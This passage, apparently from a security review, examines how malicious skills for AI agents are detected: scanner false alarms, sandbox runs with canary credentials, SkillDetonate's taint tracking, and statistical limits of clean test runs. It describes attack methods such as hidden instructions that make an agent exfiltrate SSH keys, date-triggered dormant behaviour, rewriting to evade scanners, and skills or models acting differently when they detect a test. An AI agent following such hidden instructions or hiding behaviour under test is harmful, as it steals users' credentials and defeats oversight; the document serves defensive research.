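Many of the real cases are also copies. When *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* removed duplicates from the same 703 skills, 193 remained, and it could confirm malicious intent in only 148. VirusTotal was therefore credited repeatedly for recognising the same few campaigns. It probably also had an advantage because *MalSkillBench* found these skills through public reports, which antivirus companies also read.

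The full collection has the opposite weakness, because it spreads its generated attacks across 108 combinations of method and goal, many of which real attackers have hardly used. Neither 21.6% nor 87.9% is a good estimate of the chance that VirusTotal will catch the next malicious skill. The two numbers do support treating a clean antivirus result as decent evidence against known malware, but poor evidence against a skill that steals data in some other way.

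### False alarms

Scanners with language models catch more, but they also flag many harmless skills. For *Malicious Or Not* (2026), Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues collected 238,180 skills from three marketplaces and GitHub. The share flagged ranged from 3.8% for the scanner Socket on skills.sh to 41.9% for OpenClaw's own scanner on ClawHub. On skills.sh, they compared five scanners on the same 27,111 skills. Of these, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner and 33 by all five.

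The researchers then examined the repositories containing a sample of skills that two scanners had both rated risky. A language model read extracts from each repository and assessed whether its code and documentation fitted the skill. Of 2,887 cases, only 15 (0.52%) were in repositories that looked suspicious and weren't security tools.

This is good evidence that most of the alarms were false, but the 0.52% figure doesn't measure the share of flagged skills that are malicious. A malicious skill can be in an ordinary-looking repository, and an attacker can write documentation to match. The sample also left out ClawHub, whose skills have no repository to compare them with, and the human check covered only 18 repositories.

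*Demystifying Detectors* found that the largest group of false alarms, 36%, concerned access to credentials or local settings. One skill that makes phone calls for the user was blocked for sending its API key, a kind of password for software, to the company that had issued the key. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), which describes a library of skills for researchers, reports the same mistake in scans of its own skills. But a similar warning there was genuine, and the publisher fixed the problem. A user can often tell whether such a warning is genuine by checking where the key goes.

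The false alarm rate also depends on which language model the scanner uses. With GPT-5.4, SkillSpector caught 94.2% of the malicious skills in *Demystifying Detectors* and flagged 22.2% of the harmless skills. With Qwen3.6, a small open model, it caught 68.7% and flagged 7.0%. Two marketplaces could therefore both advertise SkillSpector while one runs a much stricter check than the other.

### Malicious skills on sites that scan

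The scanners raise all these false alarms and still let malicious skills through. *MalSkills* confirmed 400 malicious skills among the 620 that its detector had flagged. Of those 400, 262 were on marketplaces that already advertised security checks: 230 on ClawHub, 25 on Skills Directory and 7 on skills.sh. Nobody had publicly reported these 262 before.

The paper doesn't give each listing's verdict. Some of the ClawHub skills may have carried a warning, since the site leaves suspicious skills available. Even so, 262 malicious skills had been listed on sites where a user might reasonably assume that scanning had removed them.

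Marketplaces tune some checks to avoid accusing honest publishers, so those checks can miss malicious skills. In *Demystifying Detectors*, ClawHub's rule engine blocked none of the harmless skills and only 7.4% of the malicious ones. Attackers also adapt, and the skills they disguise often pass scanners.

Scanners also pass some malicious skills after detecting the malicious behaviour. SkillSpector missed 454 malicious samples across its tests with three language models. In 203 of them, it reported the behaviour but rated it too mild to block the skill. A.I.G missed 412, and in 324 of them its language model detected the behaviour but classified it as harmless or outside its task.

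### Using the full report

Because of these misses, the findings behind a verdict are often more useful than the verdict. ClawHub links each listing to its full audit. A low-rated finding that the skill sends files to an unfamiliar address deserves attention even under a clean verdict, especially if the skill's purpose doesn't require sending anything. It's also worth checking that each scanner returned a result for the version on offer.

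A "malicious" verdict deserves much more weight than a "suspicious" one. ClawScan labelled only 206 of 67,453 skills malicious, and that label is a good reason not to install a skill unless there is strong evidence of a mistake. It doesn't always mean that the skill attacks its user, since one of the 206 was a browser tool that promoted ways around websites' bot checks. ClawScan labelled 37.8% of the marketplace suspicious, so that label is better treated as a reason to read the scanner's explanation than as an accusation.

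Skills from outside the marketplace may have no audit page, but users can scan them with ClawScan, which is available as a separate program. Its instructions on pkg.go.dev show how to run SkillSpector, A.I.G and Snyk's scanner on a local folder, although the sample commands need access keys for outside services. Running several scanners is worthwhile because they rarely agree, but each extra one adds its own false alarms.

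## Running a skill in a sandbox and recording what it does

A behavioural test can catch a disguised skill that scanners miss, because the skill still has to act to do harm. The better sandbox tests caught about 85% to 97% of malicious skills in their main trials and flagged about 2% to 8% of harmless ones.

A recorded theft is strong evidence against a skill, but a clean record is weaker evidence in its favour, because a malicious skill may do nothing wrong during the test. In one study of malicious skills that testing missed, the most common reason for a miss was that the agent read the malicious instruction but did not follow it.

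### Building the sandbox

The tester first needs an environment they can delete after the test. Most researchers use a container, which has its own files but shares the core of the host's operating system. Liu and colleagues gave each skill a container with Ubuntu Linux, Python, Node.js and 2 GB of memory. Containers start quickly and use few resources, but malware can sometimes break out of one through a flaw in the shared core. A virtual machine is slower but safer, so it is the better choice for someone testing a single skill at home.

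A Linux sandbox can't run the Windows trojan or the Mac password stealer from ClawHavoc, though it can record a skill's attempt to download them. A sandbox with the same operating system as the user's would reveal more, but it takes more work to set up and reset.

The tester also has to decide whether to let the skill reach the internet. Blocking outgoing traffic protects other people, but it prevents a malicious skill from downloading the harmful program it was built to install. Liu and colleagues recorded outgoing traffic without forwarding it. Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) let connections through in *Cloak and Detonate*. Their system never gives the skill a real secret, so there is little to steal, but a downloaded program could still attack other computers.

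Many skills need an account or application that the sandbox lacks. *Runtime Skill Audit* (Lan and Xiao, 2026) supplied fake programs, such as an imitation Gmail command, that record what the skill tries to do with them. If a run failed because of a missing file or permission, a language model repaired the setup and tried again. A fake mailbox won't contain everything a real one does, so some skills may behave differently in the test.

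### Planting canary credentials

A canary credential is a fake key or password that the tester plants to detect theft. It should look real, unlock nothing and be stored where a real one would be, such as the standard folder for SSH keys. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used new values for every run, so a leaked value identified the skill and the run that leaked it.

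A standard set of canaries is easy to reuse, but it won't catch a skill that targets something else, such as a cryptocurrency wallet. *SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a language model to read each skill first and create decoys that match its suspicious parts. Without the decoys, the system's detection rate fell from 96% to 80% on one benchmark and from 95% to 84% on another. But if the model misses a suspicious part, it won't create a decoy for it.

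Finding a canary file's value in outgoing traffic is much better evidence of theft than seeing the skill open the file. Opening it doesn't prove theft, because a backup skill may open every file it can find.

The sandbox usually has to contain one real credential, because the agent needs a key to reach its language model. The tester can reduce the risk by creating a separate key with a low spending limit and cancelling it after the test.

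### Choosing the agent and the tasks

The simplest test runs the skill's scripts directly. It misses malicious instructions, which do nothing until an agent reads them, so the sandbox needs an agent that loads the skill in the normal way. Users get the most relevant results by testing with the agent and model they already use. A model that follows instructions more readily may expose more harmful behaviour, but some of it might never occur on the user's machine.

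To give the agent tasks, Liu and colleagues had a language model write typical, unusual and adversarial requests for each skill. For the PDF skill described earlier, a tester might ask the agent to fill in an ordinary form, then a damaged one, and check whether anything accesses the fake keys.

Generic requests rarely trigger hidden behaviour, though they are easy to write. When Li, Ying and colleagues ran their system without having it study the skills' files first, it raised no false alarms but caught only 8% of the malicious skills on one benchmark and 4% on the other. The full system caught 96% and 95%.

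Zhao and colleagues likewise based their requests on a scanner's findings. If the scanner flagged a skill for possibly stealing an SSH key, they could plant a fake one and ask the agent for help with a private code repository, a job that normally requires such a key. They worded requests as a normal user would, without mentioning security. This method reaches suspicious code far more often, but it doesn't target threats the scanner missed.

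### Running the skill more than once

An agent may follow an instruction in one run and skip it in the next, so a single run can mislead. Liu and colleagues ran each skill three to five times with different inputs and a 60-second limit. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) allowed 300 seconds, and Ji and colleagues allowed 900. Longer limits catch slower attacks, but the tester can process fewer skills.

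Testers should do some runs without the skill, because agents explore folders and open configuration files on their own, which a tester could wrongly attribute to the skill. Li, Ying and colleagues run every task four times, with and without the skill, and with and without the decoy. They discard any effect that also occurs without the skill. When they omitted this comparison, the average false-positive rate rose from 3.2% to 10.0%.

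### Recording and judging the results

The most important things to record are which files the skill opens or changes, which programs it starts, and which servers it contacts. Liu and colleagues recorded these with ordinary Linux tools: auditd for files, strace for a program's requests to the operating system, and tcpdump for network traffic. The recording should be made outside the agent, because a malicious skill can instruct the agent to leave things out of its own report.

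These logs are long and need filtering. They may also show that a skill sent encrypted data but not what the data contained. Some sandboxes decrypt the traffic, but this makes the setup more complicated.

The tester then compares the log with the skill's stated purpose. Li, Ying and colleagues give the example of oura-briefing, a skill described as deleting temporary files only after the user confirms. They put decoy files in the folder it cleans and ran the task with the skill on and off, without confirming anything. The files disappeared only when the skill was on. One scanner had passed the skill based on its written description.

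Zhao and colleagues gave each suspicion one of three results. "Confirmed" meant that the harm occurred, and "refuted" meant that the suspicious operation ran under full monitoring without causing the harm. Everything else was "inconclusive", including runs in which the agent refused or ran out of time. This is better than pass or fail, which would count many of the inconclusive runs as passes.

Finally, a person reviews the flagged cases, because the same action can be theft in one skill and normal in another. Zhao and colleagues ran the 2,473 skills that their scanner had flagged in an April 2026 snapshot of 66,157 ClawHub skills. They examined the evidence by hand and confirmed 627 as malicious, 88% of them from two publishers. By mid-July, only 23 of the 627 were still in the registry's records, all with a warning label.

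### How Liu and colleagues got from 98,380 skills to 157

The best-known use of this procedure is the study by Liu and colleagues. The whole process took about 72 hours on one large server.

| Stage | Skills remaining |
|---|---|
| Collected from two marketplaces | 98,380 |
| Flagged by static analysis, then run in a sandbox | 4,287 |
| Showed at least one warning sign while running | 762 |
| Confirmed as malicious by two reviewers | 157 |

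The static analysis searched for 14 suspicious patterns, and a language model read the instructions. The warning signs during a run were sending out a canary credential, contacting an undocumented server, unpacking hidden code and unexpectedly seeking administrator rights. Two researchers then separately examined the logs and code of all 762 skills. They confirmed a skill as malicious only if both judged that it was at least probably malicious.

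This review confirmed only 21% of the skills with a warning sign as malicious. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools that do sensitive things, such as password managers and security testing programs. An automatic sandbox verdict based on these warning signs alone would have been wrong about four times out of five.

The paper reports a precision of 99.6%, meaning almost every skill the full process classified as malicious was malicious. The test was easy because it left out the difficult cases, such as the 605 legitimate tools and other skills that set off a warning. Its 150 malicious examples came from the 157 skills the researchers had already confirmed as malicious, and its 150 harmless examples came from skills that had matched no suspicious pattern.

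The paper also reports an average of 0.6 false alarms per batch of 60 skills. If half of each batch was malicious, precision would be about 98%. The difference is small, but it is another reason not to rely on the decimal.

*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* later reviewed the same 157 skills and found malicious intent in only 95. It classified 34 as harmless and 28 as risky or unclear. The marketplaces had removed all 157, but a cautious operator might remove a skill without being sure of its author's intent. The two studies may have used different standards, since the later one separated intent from harm. Even when a test run shows what a skill did, people may still disagree about its author's intent.

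### The 413 skills that had not been confirmed

Liu and colleagues also tried to estimate how many malicious skills they had missed. They took 413 of the 4,130 skills that static analysis had flagged but the later stages had not confirmed, and two researchers reviewed each one.

| Reviewers' judgement | Skills | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Contained a dormant trigger that the test had not activated | 385 | 93.2% |
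| Legitimate security tool | 20 | 4.9% |
| Attack that needed more than one session | 8 | 1.9% |

A dormant trigger is a condition that must be met before hidden behaviour starts, such as a certain date or type of computer. The paper's appendix calls the first group "dormant malware". If that label is right, the full set of unconfirmed skills would contain about 3,850 more malicious skills, nearly 25 times the number confirmed.

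The audit doesn't support that conclusion. Ordinary software often contains conditions, and a deployment tool may have good reason to act only on a live server. The reviewers saw the condition in the code but didn't observe any resulting harm. The researchers had required observed behaviour for the 157 confirmed skills.

The numbers also fit poorly with the rest of the paper. A random tenth of the unconfirmed skills should include about 60 of the 605 that had shown a warning sign. Most of those 605 were legitimate tools, so the sample should contain more than 30 legitimate tools, but the reviewers counted 20. They also had no category for harmless skills that static analysis had flagged by mistake, even though such mistakes are common. Some of the 385 are probably malicious, but the number is unknown.

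The other 94,093 skills had matched no pattern, and the researchers ran only about 150 of them, as harmless examples. Any malicious skill that avoided the 14 patterns would be in this group. Running 64 skills at a time for 60 seconds each, the same server could have tested them all in about a day, but reviewing the results would have taken much longer.

*Beyond Maliciousness* avoided this filter by selecting 6,309 listings to run whether or not they looked suspicious. About one in 20 received a threat verdict. The verdicts were automatic and human review was still in progress, so this figure is not an estimate of how many skills are malicious.

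### SkillDetonate

If a skill compresses or encrypts a stolen canary credential before sending it, a search of the outgoing traffic won't find the credential's text. Ji and colleagues built SkillDetonate, which instead tracks the path the credential takes.

The system puts a layer between the sandboxed programs and the disk. When a program opens a file in the skill's own folder, the layer returns the real contents. For a sensitive file outside that folder, such as an SSH key, it returns a marker like #data7 in place of the secret. For any other file outside the folder, it reports that the file doesn't exist.

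SkillDetonate then tracks the marker in two ways. First, it records every file that programs read or write and every program they start. If a program reads a marked file, SkillDetonate also marks everything that program writes afterwards, so it can follow the data without recognising it, even if the program encrypts it. The second method is similar, but tracks values that a program encodes and sends without saving them to a file.

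The second way covers text the agent writes. A language model can copy a password into a command or message, and a record of file activity wouldn't show that. But here the agent has seen only #data7, so any command containing #data7 must include data from the sensitive file.

Skills can also create new instructions while they run, for example by decoding them from a data file. When a skill writes a new instruction file in its own folder, SkillDetonate gives that file to the same agent to follow. Otherwise the test might end before the harmful part began.

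The final verdict comes from two rules. Marked data must not reach a server outside an approved list, and the skill must not write outside approved folders or install or run programs from untrusted sources.

### Following one stolen key

Suppose a skill offers to back up photos, but its author has hidden a second set of instructions in a data file.

1. The agent follows SKILL.md and runs a setup script. The script decodes the data file and saves the result as steps.md.
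2. SkillDetonate notices the new instruction file and gives it to the agent.
3. The new instructions tell the agent to read the user's SSH key "to check access". The agent opens the key file and receives #data7.
4. The agent copies #data7 into report.txt, and SkillDetonate marks that file.
5. A script reads report.txt, encrypts it and saves it as report.bin. Nobody could find #data7 in the new file, but SkillDetonate marks it because the script had read a marked file.
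6. An upload program reads report.bin and connects to an unapproved server. SkillDetonate reports a violation and labels the skill malicious.

The thief receives an encrypted copy of "#data7", which is worthless.

This design also has drawbacks. The tester must approve every server that a skill legitimately sends a key to, or get a false alarm. The marker can't log in to anything, so the test would miss harmful behaviour that starts only after a successful login. And a program that reads a key for a good reason will mark unrelated files it writes later.

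### How well SkillDetonate works

Ji and colleagues compared SkillDetonate with a scanner from Cisco and with an agent that they simply asked whether each skill was malicious. They also show that attackers can disguise malicious skills so that most scanners fail to flag them while the attacks still work. The table therefore includes disguised skills, with results averaged over two kinds of disguise.

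| Share of skills flagged | SkillDetonate | Cisco | Agent's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic malicious skills | 98% | 64% | 55% |
| The same skills, disguised | 96% | 15% | 65% |
| Real malicious skills | 88% | 99% | 84% |
| The same skills, disguised | 87% | 10% | 68% |
| Harmless skills, original and disguised | 2% | 11% | 14% |

SkillDetonate caught about 97% of the attacks overall on the synthetic benchmark and 87% of 622 real malicious skills. Cisco's scanner did better on the real skills in their original form, so a sandbox test shouldn't replace a scan. Disguising the skills made almost no difference to the sandbox's results, which was its advantage over the scanner.

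The 2% false-positive rate comes from three false alarms on 150 harmless examples, all variants of synthetic benchmark skills. The paper gives no rate for harmless skills from a real marketplace, where legitimate uses of credentials are more varied.

The 87% is probably an overestimate. The real skills came from MalSkillBench's collection of 703, but the researchers left out 81 whose attacks they couldn't reproduce in one Linux sandbox. If those 81 count as misses, the detection rate for skills in their original form falls from 88% to about 78%. The collection also contains duplicates, so the 622 skills tested represent far fewer distinct attacks.

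Ji and colleagues also switched off parts of the system to measure what each contributed. Without marker tracking, SkillDetonate caught almost as many attacks (96%), but false positives rose from 2% to 16% because it could no longer distinguish a skill that reads a key and also uses the internet from one that sends the key away. Without the feature that follows new instructions, the detection rate for skills that unpack themselves while running fell from 95% to 30%.

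### When the agent doesn't follow the instruction

Ji and colleagues examined every real malicious skill that SkillDetonate missed. In most cases, the agent read the malicious instruction but didn't carry it out, so there was no harmful action to record. In others, the attack needed something the sandbox didn't have, such as an account or a server that had since shut down. A few runs reached the 15-minute limit.

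A clean result depends partly on how cautious the test agent was, since the agent may have ignored a harmful instruction in the skill. This makes it hard to know what the result means for a user. The skill may do no harm if the user's own agent would also ignore the instruction, but another model might obey it, and so might the same model after a differently worded request.

Ji and colleagues suggest training a special agent that carries out every instruction in a skill. This would expose more attacks but require a very secure sandbox. They acknowledge that no sandbox can guarantee that every hidden behaviour will appear.

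Other researchers treat a refusal as evidence. Lan and Xiao gave the verdict "harmful blocked" to a skill named report-brief-sync, which appeared to tidy up reports. Its helper script was written to search the text for words such as "archive", assemble the location of the agent's login file from several pieces and prepare to send the file to a remote server. The agent read the script and refused to run it. Nothing left the sandbox, but Lan and Xiao still classified the skill as malicious.

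That verdict was right, but the agent reached it by reading the code, as a scanner does, and a well-disguised script might not have alarmed it. Refusals are still worth recording if the report separates them from harmful actions that took place. If a test agent refuses part of a skill, the user should read that part before installing the skill.

### Newer sandbox tests

Three other systems published since June 2026 combine running a skill with reading its files.

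| Test | What the researchers tested | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lan and Xiao, June | 50 malicious and 50 harmless skills | 88% | 8% |
| Li, Ying and colleagues, August | Two benchmarks of malicious and harmless skills | 96% and 95% | 4% and 2% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues, November | 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills | 85% | 8% |

The samples differ, so the table can't show which system is best. For example, Lan and Xiao's malicious skills were partly generated for research, while Truong-Le and colleagues took half of theirs from a collection kept by the company Datadog.

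Truong-Le and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that running a skill helps distinguish malicious skills from harmless ones. They gave the same language-model system different information about the same 140 skills. With only the skill's contents, it caught 54 of the 80 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 21 of the 60 harmless ones. With the sandbox record added, it caught 63 and wrongly flagged five. Adding a scanner's findings raised the number caught to 68 without increasing the false alarms.

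Some of this improvement may have come from having another capable model review each skill. The agent in the sandbox, Claude Opus 4.8, was instructed to inspect each skill and to skip and record anything dangerous. Its written comments became part of the evidence for the final verdict, which came from a different model, Qwen3.5.

Lan and Xiao also tested whether attackers could escape detection by repeatedly rewriting 20 malicious skills. Two scanners caught all 20 at first and none after one or two rounds of rewriting, while the sandbox test still caught 19 or 20. The attackers chose their rewrites by checking them against the scanners, so the experiment shows that skills rewritten to evade a scanner don't necessarily evade a sandbox. It doesn't show how well the sandbox would detect skills rewritten to evade it.

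### What testing costs

SkillDetonate takes about 153 seconds and 14,100 tokens per skill, compared with 21 seconds and 5,600 tokens for Cisco's scanner. The system from Li, Ying and colleagues took between 52 and 119 seconds, depending on the benchmark. But on the slowest benchmark, it sent about 188,000 tokens per skill to the language model, partly because it runs each task four times.

These costs are manageable for a marketplace. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* collected 85,130 skills from ClawHub. With 64 sandboxes running at once, SkillDetonate could test them all in about two and a half days, using around 1.2 billion tokens. That would cost about $1,200 at $1 per million tokens.

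Human review would probably cost more. A 2% false-positive rate would produce about 1,700 false alarms on a site of that size. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take more than 400 hours, and new releases would add more. Skipping the review would be unfair to honest publishers, given how many sandbox warnings Liu and colleagues rejected after a closer look.

There is little sign that any marketplace routinely runs skills to look for malicious behaviour. *Demystifying Detectors* lists the security checks on five marketplaces. The checks with public code, including three on ClawHub, all work by reading files. The three services on skills.sh are closed-source, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them runs skills. The other two large sites, skillsmp.com and skills.rest, had no scanner. NVIDIA's live evaluation on ClawHub does run skills, but it mainly measures usefulness.

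Companies can buy a sandbox test separately. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) describes SandyClaw, a Permiso Security product that runs a skill and records the model's actions, network requests, file changes and attempts to read environment variables, where programs often keep keys. SandyClaw also decrypts outgoing traffic to look for stolen data.

An individual can do a simpler version for a single skill with a virtual machine, a few fake keys and a network monitor. Running the skill takes minutes, but setting up the machine and reading the logs may take an afternoon. That is reasonable for a skill that will handle company credentials or money, but few people would do it for a skill that formats documents. They could instead always run such a skill in a container with no access to their files or keys, so there is much less to steal if the skill is malicious.

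## How much a clean test run proves

Repeated clean runs can show that a skill rarely does harm by accident. Three hundred clean runs, for example, support an accident rate of about 1% or less. Clean runs are much weaker evidence against deliberate harm, because a malicious author can choose when the harm happens. If the author programmed the skill to wait until next March, clean runs before then would not reduce the risk.

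### The bound for accidents

Suppose an honest author publishes a skill that tidies folders, and a bug makes it delete the wrong file in a fraction p of runs. If the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean runs, a tester can ask how large p could be before such a record had less than a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a skill passes all n test runs, the upper bound on its failure rate at 95% confidence is roughly 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were above the bound, fewer than one in 20 such series of runs would come out clean.

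The table uses SkillDetonate's average of 153 seconds per skill as the time for one run.

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate still plausible | Machine time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 13 minutes |
| 300 | 1% | 13 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 53 days |

Five runs, the most that Liu and colleagues gave each skill, can't rule out a bug that occurs in 40% of runs. The 53-day test in the last row would take about 20 hours on 64 sandboxes, so a marketplace could run it on a few important skills. But even with a failure rate of 0.01%, someone who runs the skill ten times a day would have a 31% chance of at least one failure within a year.

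Engineers met this problem long before AI agents existed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. That observer's probability of another t clean hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. Critical aircraft systems are supposed to fail less than once in a billion hours. Without other evidence, it would take a billion hours of clean testing, or about 114,000 years, to establish an even chance of another billion clean hours. In data from several large systems, about a third of the faults were so rare that each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

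A skill that tidies folders doesn't need the reliability of an aircraft, so testing can settle a good deal about the accidental damage it might do. Computers have also become much cheaper. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at the problem, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted that very long simulated tests had become feasible, which moved the doubt to the test equipment and the method of judging the results. Even 30,000 clean runs of a skill are weak evidence if the sandbox doesn't record the kind of damage a bug would cause.

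### Runs that never reach the harmful part

The bound also assumes that test runs resemble real use, which is easy to get wrong. Zhao and colleagues describe a skill called pptx_skill that creates and edits presentations. After editing an existing presentation, the agent is required by the skill's instructions to run a "backup" script, which uploads the file to an outside server. A tester who only asks for new presentations would never trigger the script, even in 30,000 runs.

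Their own testing procedure avoids this mistake because it clears a suspicious operation only if it ran under full monitoring. A tester can likewise apply the formula only to the runs that reached the part in question. If the agent ran a script in 30 out of 300 tests, the bound for that script is 9.5%, not the 1% that all 300 tests would give.

### When the author chooses the moment

Suppose two skills are identical, except that one starts stealing SSH keys on 1 March 2027. A tester runs each skill 30,000 times in December 2026, and every run is clean. Both skills were certain to pass, so the results don't help the tester tell them apart or make either one less likely to be malicious.

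The formula gives both skills a failure rate below 0.01%. That is true of both in December, but on 1 March one skill's rate jumps to 100%. The formula correctly estimates the rate under the test conditions, but the attacker decides whether those conditions will last.

Repeating the test would work against an attacker who left the timing to chance, but a careful attacker has no reason to do that. If a skill had a 1 in 1,000 chance of stealing keys on each run, 300 runs would have a 26% chance of catching it and 3,000 runs a 95% chance.

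The tester can respond by moving the sandbox's clock forward, but an attacker can use many conditions besides the date. Lan and Xiao describe a file organiser with a rule that sends .json files away for "review". The rule is almost harmless on an empty test machine, but on a real one it could send away auth.json, a file of login details.

Testing every combination of conditions soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the machine has a cryptocurrency wallet, make 1,024 combinations, which would take about 44 hours of machine time to test. Twenty conditions would take about five years, and the attacker could still have used a condition that wasn't tested.

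### Why no general test can settle the matter

Better equipment can't remove this limit entirely, because no program can examine every skill, always finish, and always answer correctly whether the skill will ever do harm. If such a tester existed, an attacker could put a copy of it inside a new skill and have the skill run that copy on its own code. The skill could then do nothing if the answer was "harmful" and delete the user's files if the answer was "harmless", so either answer would be wrong.

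Computer scientists call such a question undecidable. Fred Cohen made this kind of argument about computer viruses in the 1980s, and Ji and colleagues point out that the limit also applies to skills.

The proof rules out a tester that is right about every possible skill, but not one that is right about nearly all the skills people publish. A tester may also answer "unknown", and a marketplace could refuse every skill that gets this answer. That would be safer for users, but it would also keep out some honest publishers' complicated skills. In practice, a test is much more likely to miss an attack because the skill runs a simple date check than because of a logical paradox.

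### The same skill can behave differently each time

An ordinary program usually does the same thing when it gets the same input, but a skill's instructions pass through a language model, which may act on them differently each time.

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) had six models attempt each of 19 tasks ten times, with the usual amount of randomness. The tasks included looking up contacts and scheduling meetings with simulated tools. On a scale where 1 means that every run used the same tools in the same order, the average was 0.87. The details agents passed to the tools, such as dates and search terms, were less consistent, averaging 0.69. This second score was 0.52 for vague requests and 0.72 for clear ones.

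Differences in these details had no measurable effect on whether the agents completed their tasks. They could matter more for security, because which file to send and to whom is the same kind of detail. If a skill tells the agent to "save a copy of anything relevant", one run might upload a harmless note and the next a password file. The tools in the experiment were harmless and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact scores may not apply to skills today.

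Newer models won't necessarily fix this. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues measured 15 models released over two years and found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy rose much faster. Their measures cover ordinary variation and faults but not deliberate attacks.

Testers can remove much of the variation. *ContractBench* (2026) fixed the model version, turned the randomness setting to zero and used a simulated clock. Three repeated runs then agreed in 86.6% of 733 combinations of model and task. This makes a test easier to reproduce but repetition less useful, because the bound assumes independent runs and 300 near-copies of one run add little evidence beyond the first.

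With normal settings, repeating a test helps. Suppose an agent follows a certain malicious instruction in one run out of five. There is a 33% chance that five test runs would all be clean, and it would take 14 runs to bring that chance below 5%. A user who ran the skill once a day would have a 79% chance of triggering the attack in the first week.

### The tested model may not be the user's

Repeating a test with one model can't show how a skill will behave with another. In Yagubyan's experiment, Llama 3.3 70B used an average of 3.3 different sequences of tools per task, while the other five models used between 1.6 and 2.2. SkillDetonate's published results come from opencode, an open-source coding agent, running a DeepSeek model. A tester can substitute another agent, but the detection rates might change.

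The choice of model matters most when the attack is in the instructions. *MalSkillBench* ran its generated attacks in a sandbox and confirmed 94.5% of those placed in code, but only 75.8% of those placed in instructions, even counting refusals. Attacks meant to change the agent's goals or answers, rather than make it run something, were the hardest to confirm.

Malicious code does the same thing whichever model starts it, but a malicious instruction works only if the model follows it. Most of the attacks SkillDetonate missed went undetected because the agent didn't follow the instruction. A clean test with a cautious model is therefore weak evidence that a skill is safe with a model that follows instructions more readily.

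### Skills and models that react to a test

Some ordinary malware checks for signs of a sandbox, such as an oddly behaving processor or no trace of a human user, and holds back its harmful behaviour if it finds them. Ji and colleagues warn that skills can do this with plain-language instructions. A skill could ask the agent to check whether it is in a sandbox and, if so, to follow different instructions, stop, or leave out the harmful steps. They describe this as a possibility and don't measure how many published skills do it.

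A skill might easily detect that it is being tested. The markers that SkillDetonate substitutes for keys, and the files it hides, make the test safe but are unusual on a working computer. More realistic decoys would help, as would running the skill in two different environments and comparing the records. Malware researchers have used that comparison to find programs that behave well only in a sandbox.

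The model may also behave differently in a test than in real use. It might refuse a malicious instruction because the setting looks artificial, then follow the same instruction on a user's machine. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during safety tests that the situation looked like a test. Those tests weren't about third-party skills, so they don't show how often this would affect a sandbox result.

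### What malware sandboxes and app stores have learned

Security companies have run suspicious programs in sandboxes for about two decades, and they have to decide how long to run each one. *Does Every Second Count?* (Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues, 2021) examined this question by running 100,000 malware samples. Of all the code that ran, 98% had done so within the first two minutes, but the runs reached only 10% to 40% of the samples' code.

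Waiting longer therefore added little, and most of the code never ran. This suggests that a tester with limited time would learn more from trying a new input than from waiting longer. The figures don't mean that 60% to 90% of the malicious behaviour stayed hidden, because some of the code that never ran was probably harmless or unused.

The best length for a test run also depends on what the tester wants to find. Küchler and colleagues cite Rossow and colleagues, who ran samples for up to an hour and saw only 23.6% of the contacted network addresses in the first five minutes. HEP Journals' *Optimizing Sandbox Execution Time to Improve Cyber Threat Intelligence Collection* (2026) summarises newer research that recommends three to five minutes for gathering intelligence about attacks.

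These times don't apply directly to skills. An agent spends part of each run waiting for its language model, so a 60-second limit may leave only a few seconds for a skill's own programs to run.

Küchler and colleagues also measured how long commercial sandboxes run a program. They uploaded a harmless one that reported back every ten seconds, and over the next month 32 sandboxes ran it, typically for 30 seconds to four minutes. Malware that did nothing for five minutes would have outlasted most of them, although four sandboxes sped up the program's pauses to counter this. Yet ordinary pauses made a notable difference to only about 3% of the malware samples, so many attackers apparently don't use even the easiest way to avoid a test.

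App stores have a similar record. Apple and Google review apps before listing them, which keeps out a lot of malware and discourages careless attackers. Harmful apps have still passed because they did nothing harmful during the review and changed later, often on a signal from the developer's server. When this happens, the phone's operating system still keeps apps apart and asks the user before an app can read contacts or use the camera. A skill usually runs with all of the user's access, so a missed attack can do more damage.

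### Why testing is still worthwhile

A test makes an attack harder, even if a determined attacker can get past it. The attacker has to find a condition that is false in the sandbox but true for enough victims. If the skill waits three months, the attacker gains nothing in the meantime, and some users will uninstall it before the date arrives. Somebody who reads the files may also notice the condition even if the test doesn't trigger it, since a date check is hard to explain in a skill that formats documents.

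Many attackers have not gone to this trouble. Two accounts published 81% of the 703 real malicious skills in *MalSkillBench*. Operators who upload hundreds of near-identical skills can tolerate losing most of them. Sandbox tests are well suited to catching such skills, and SkillDetonate caught 87% of those it could run.

The 87% rate probably overstates how well testing works, because a collection of known malware contains only what somebody has already found. It would leave out skills that are still dormant until a particular date or victim triggers them. The rate is a reasonable guide to how well testing works against the common attacks of early 2026, but not against an attacker who has planned for the test.

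Testers can improve their chances of detecting harmful behaviour by choosing runs carefully. Lan and Xiao gave their system a library of known attack patterns and lessons from earlier tests, which it used to design tasks and interpret the results. Detection rose from 82% to 88%, and false alarms fell from 16% to 8%. Lan and Xiao still warn that untested inputs, outside conditions or long interactions could trigger behaviour that their tasks missed.

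The right improvement depends on why a harmful skill might pass:

| Possible reason for a clean run | Would repeating the same run help? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| A rare bug didn't occur | Yes | More varied inputs |
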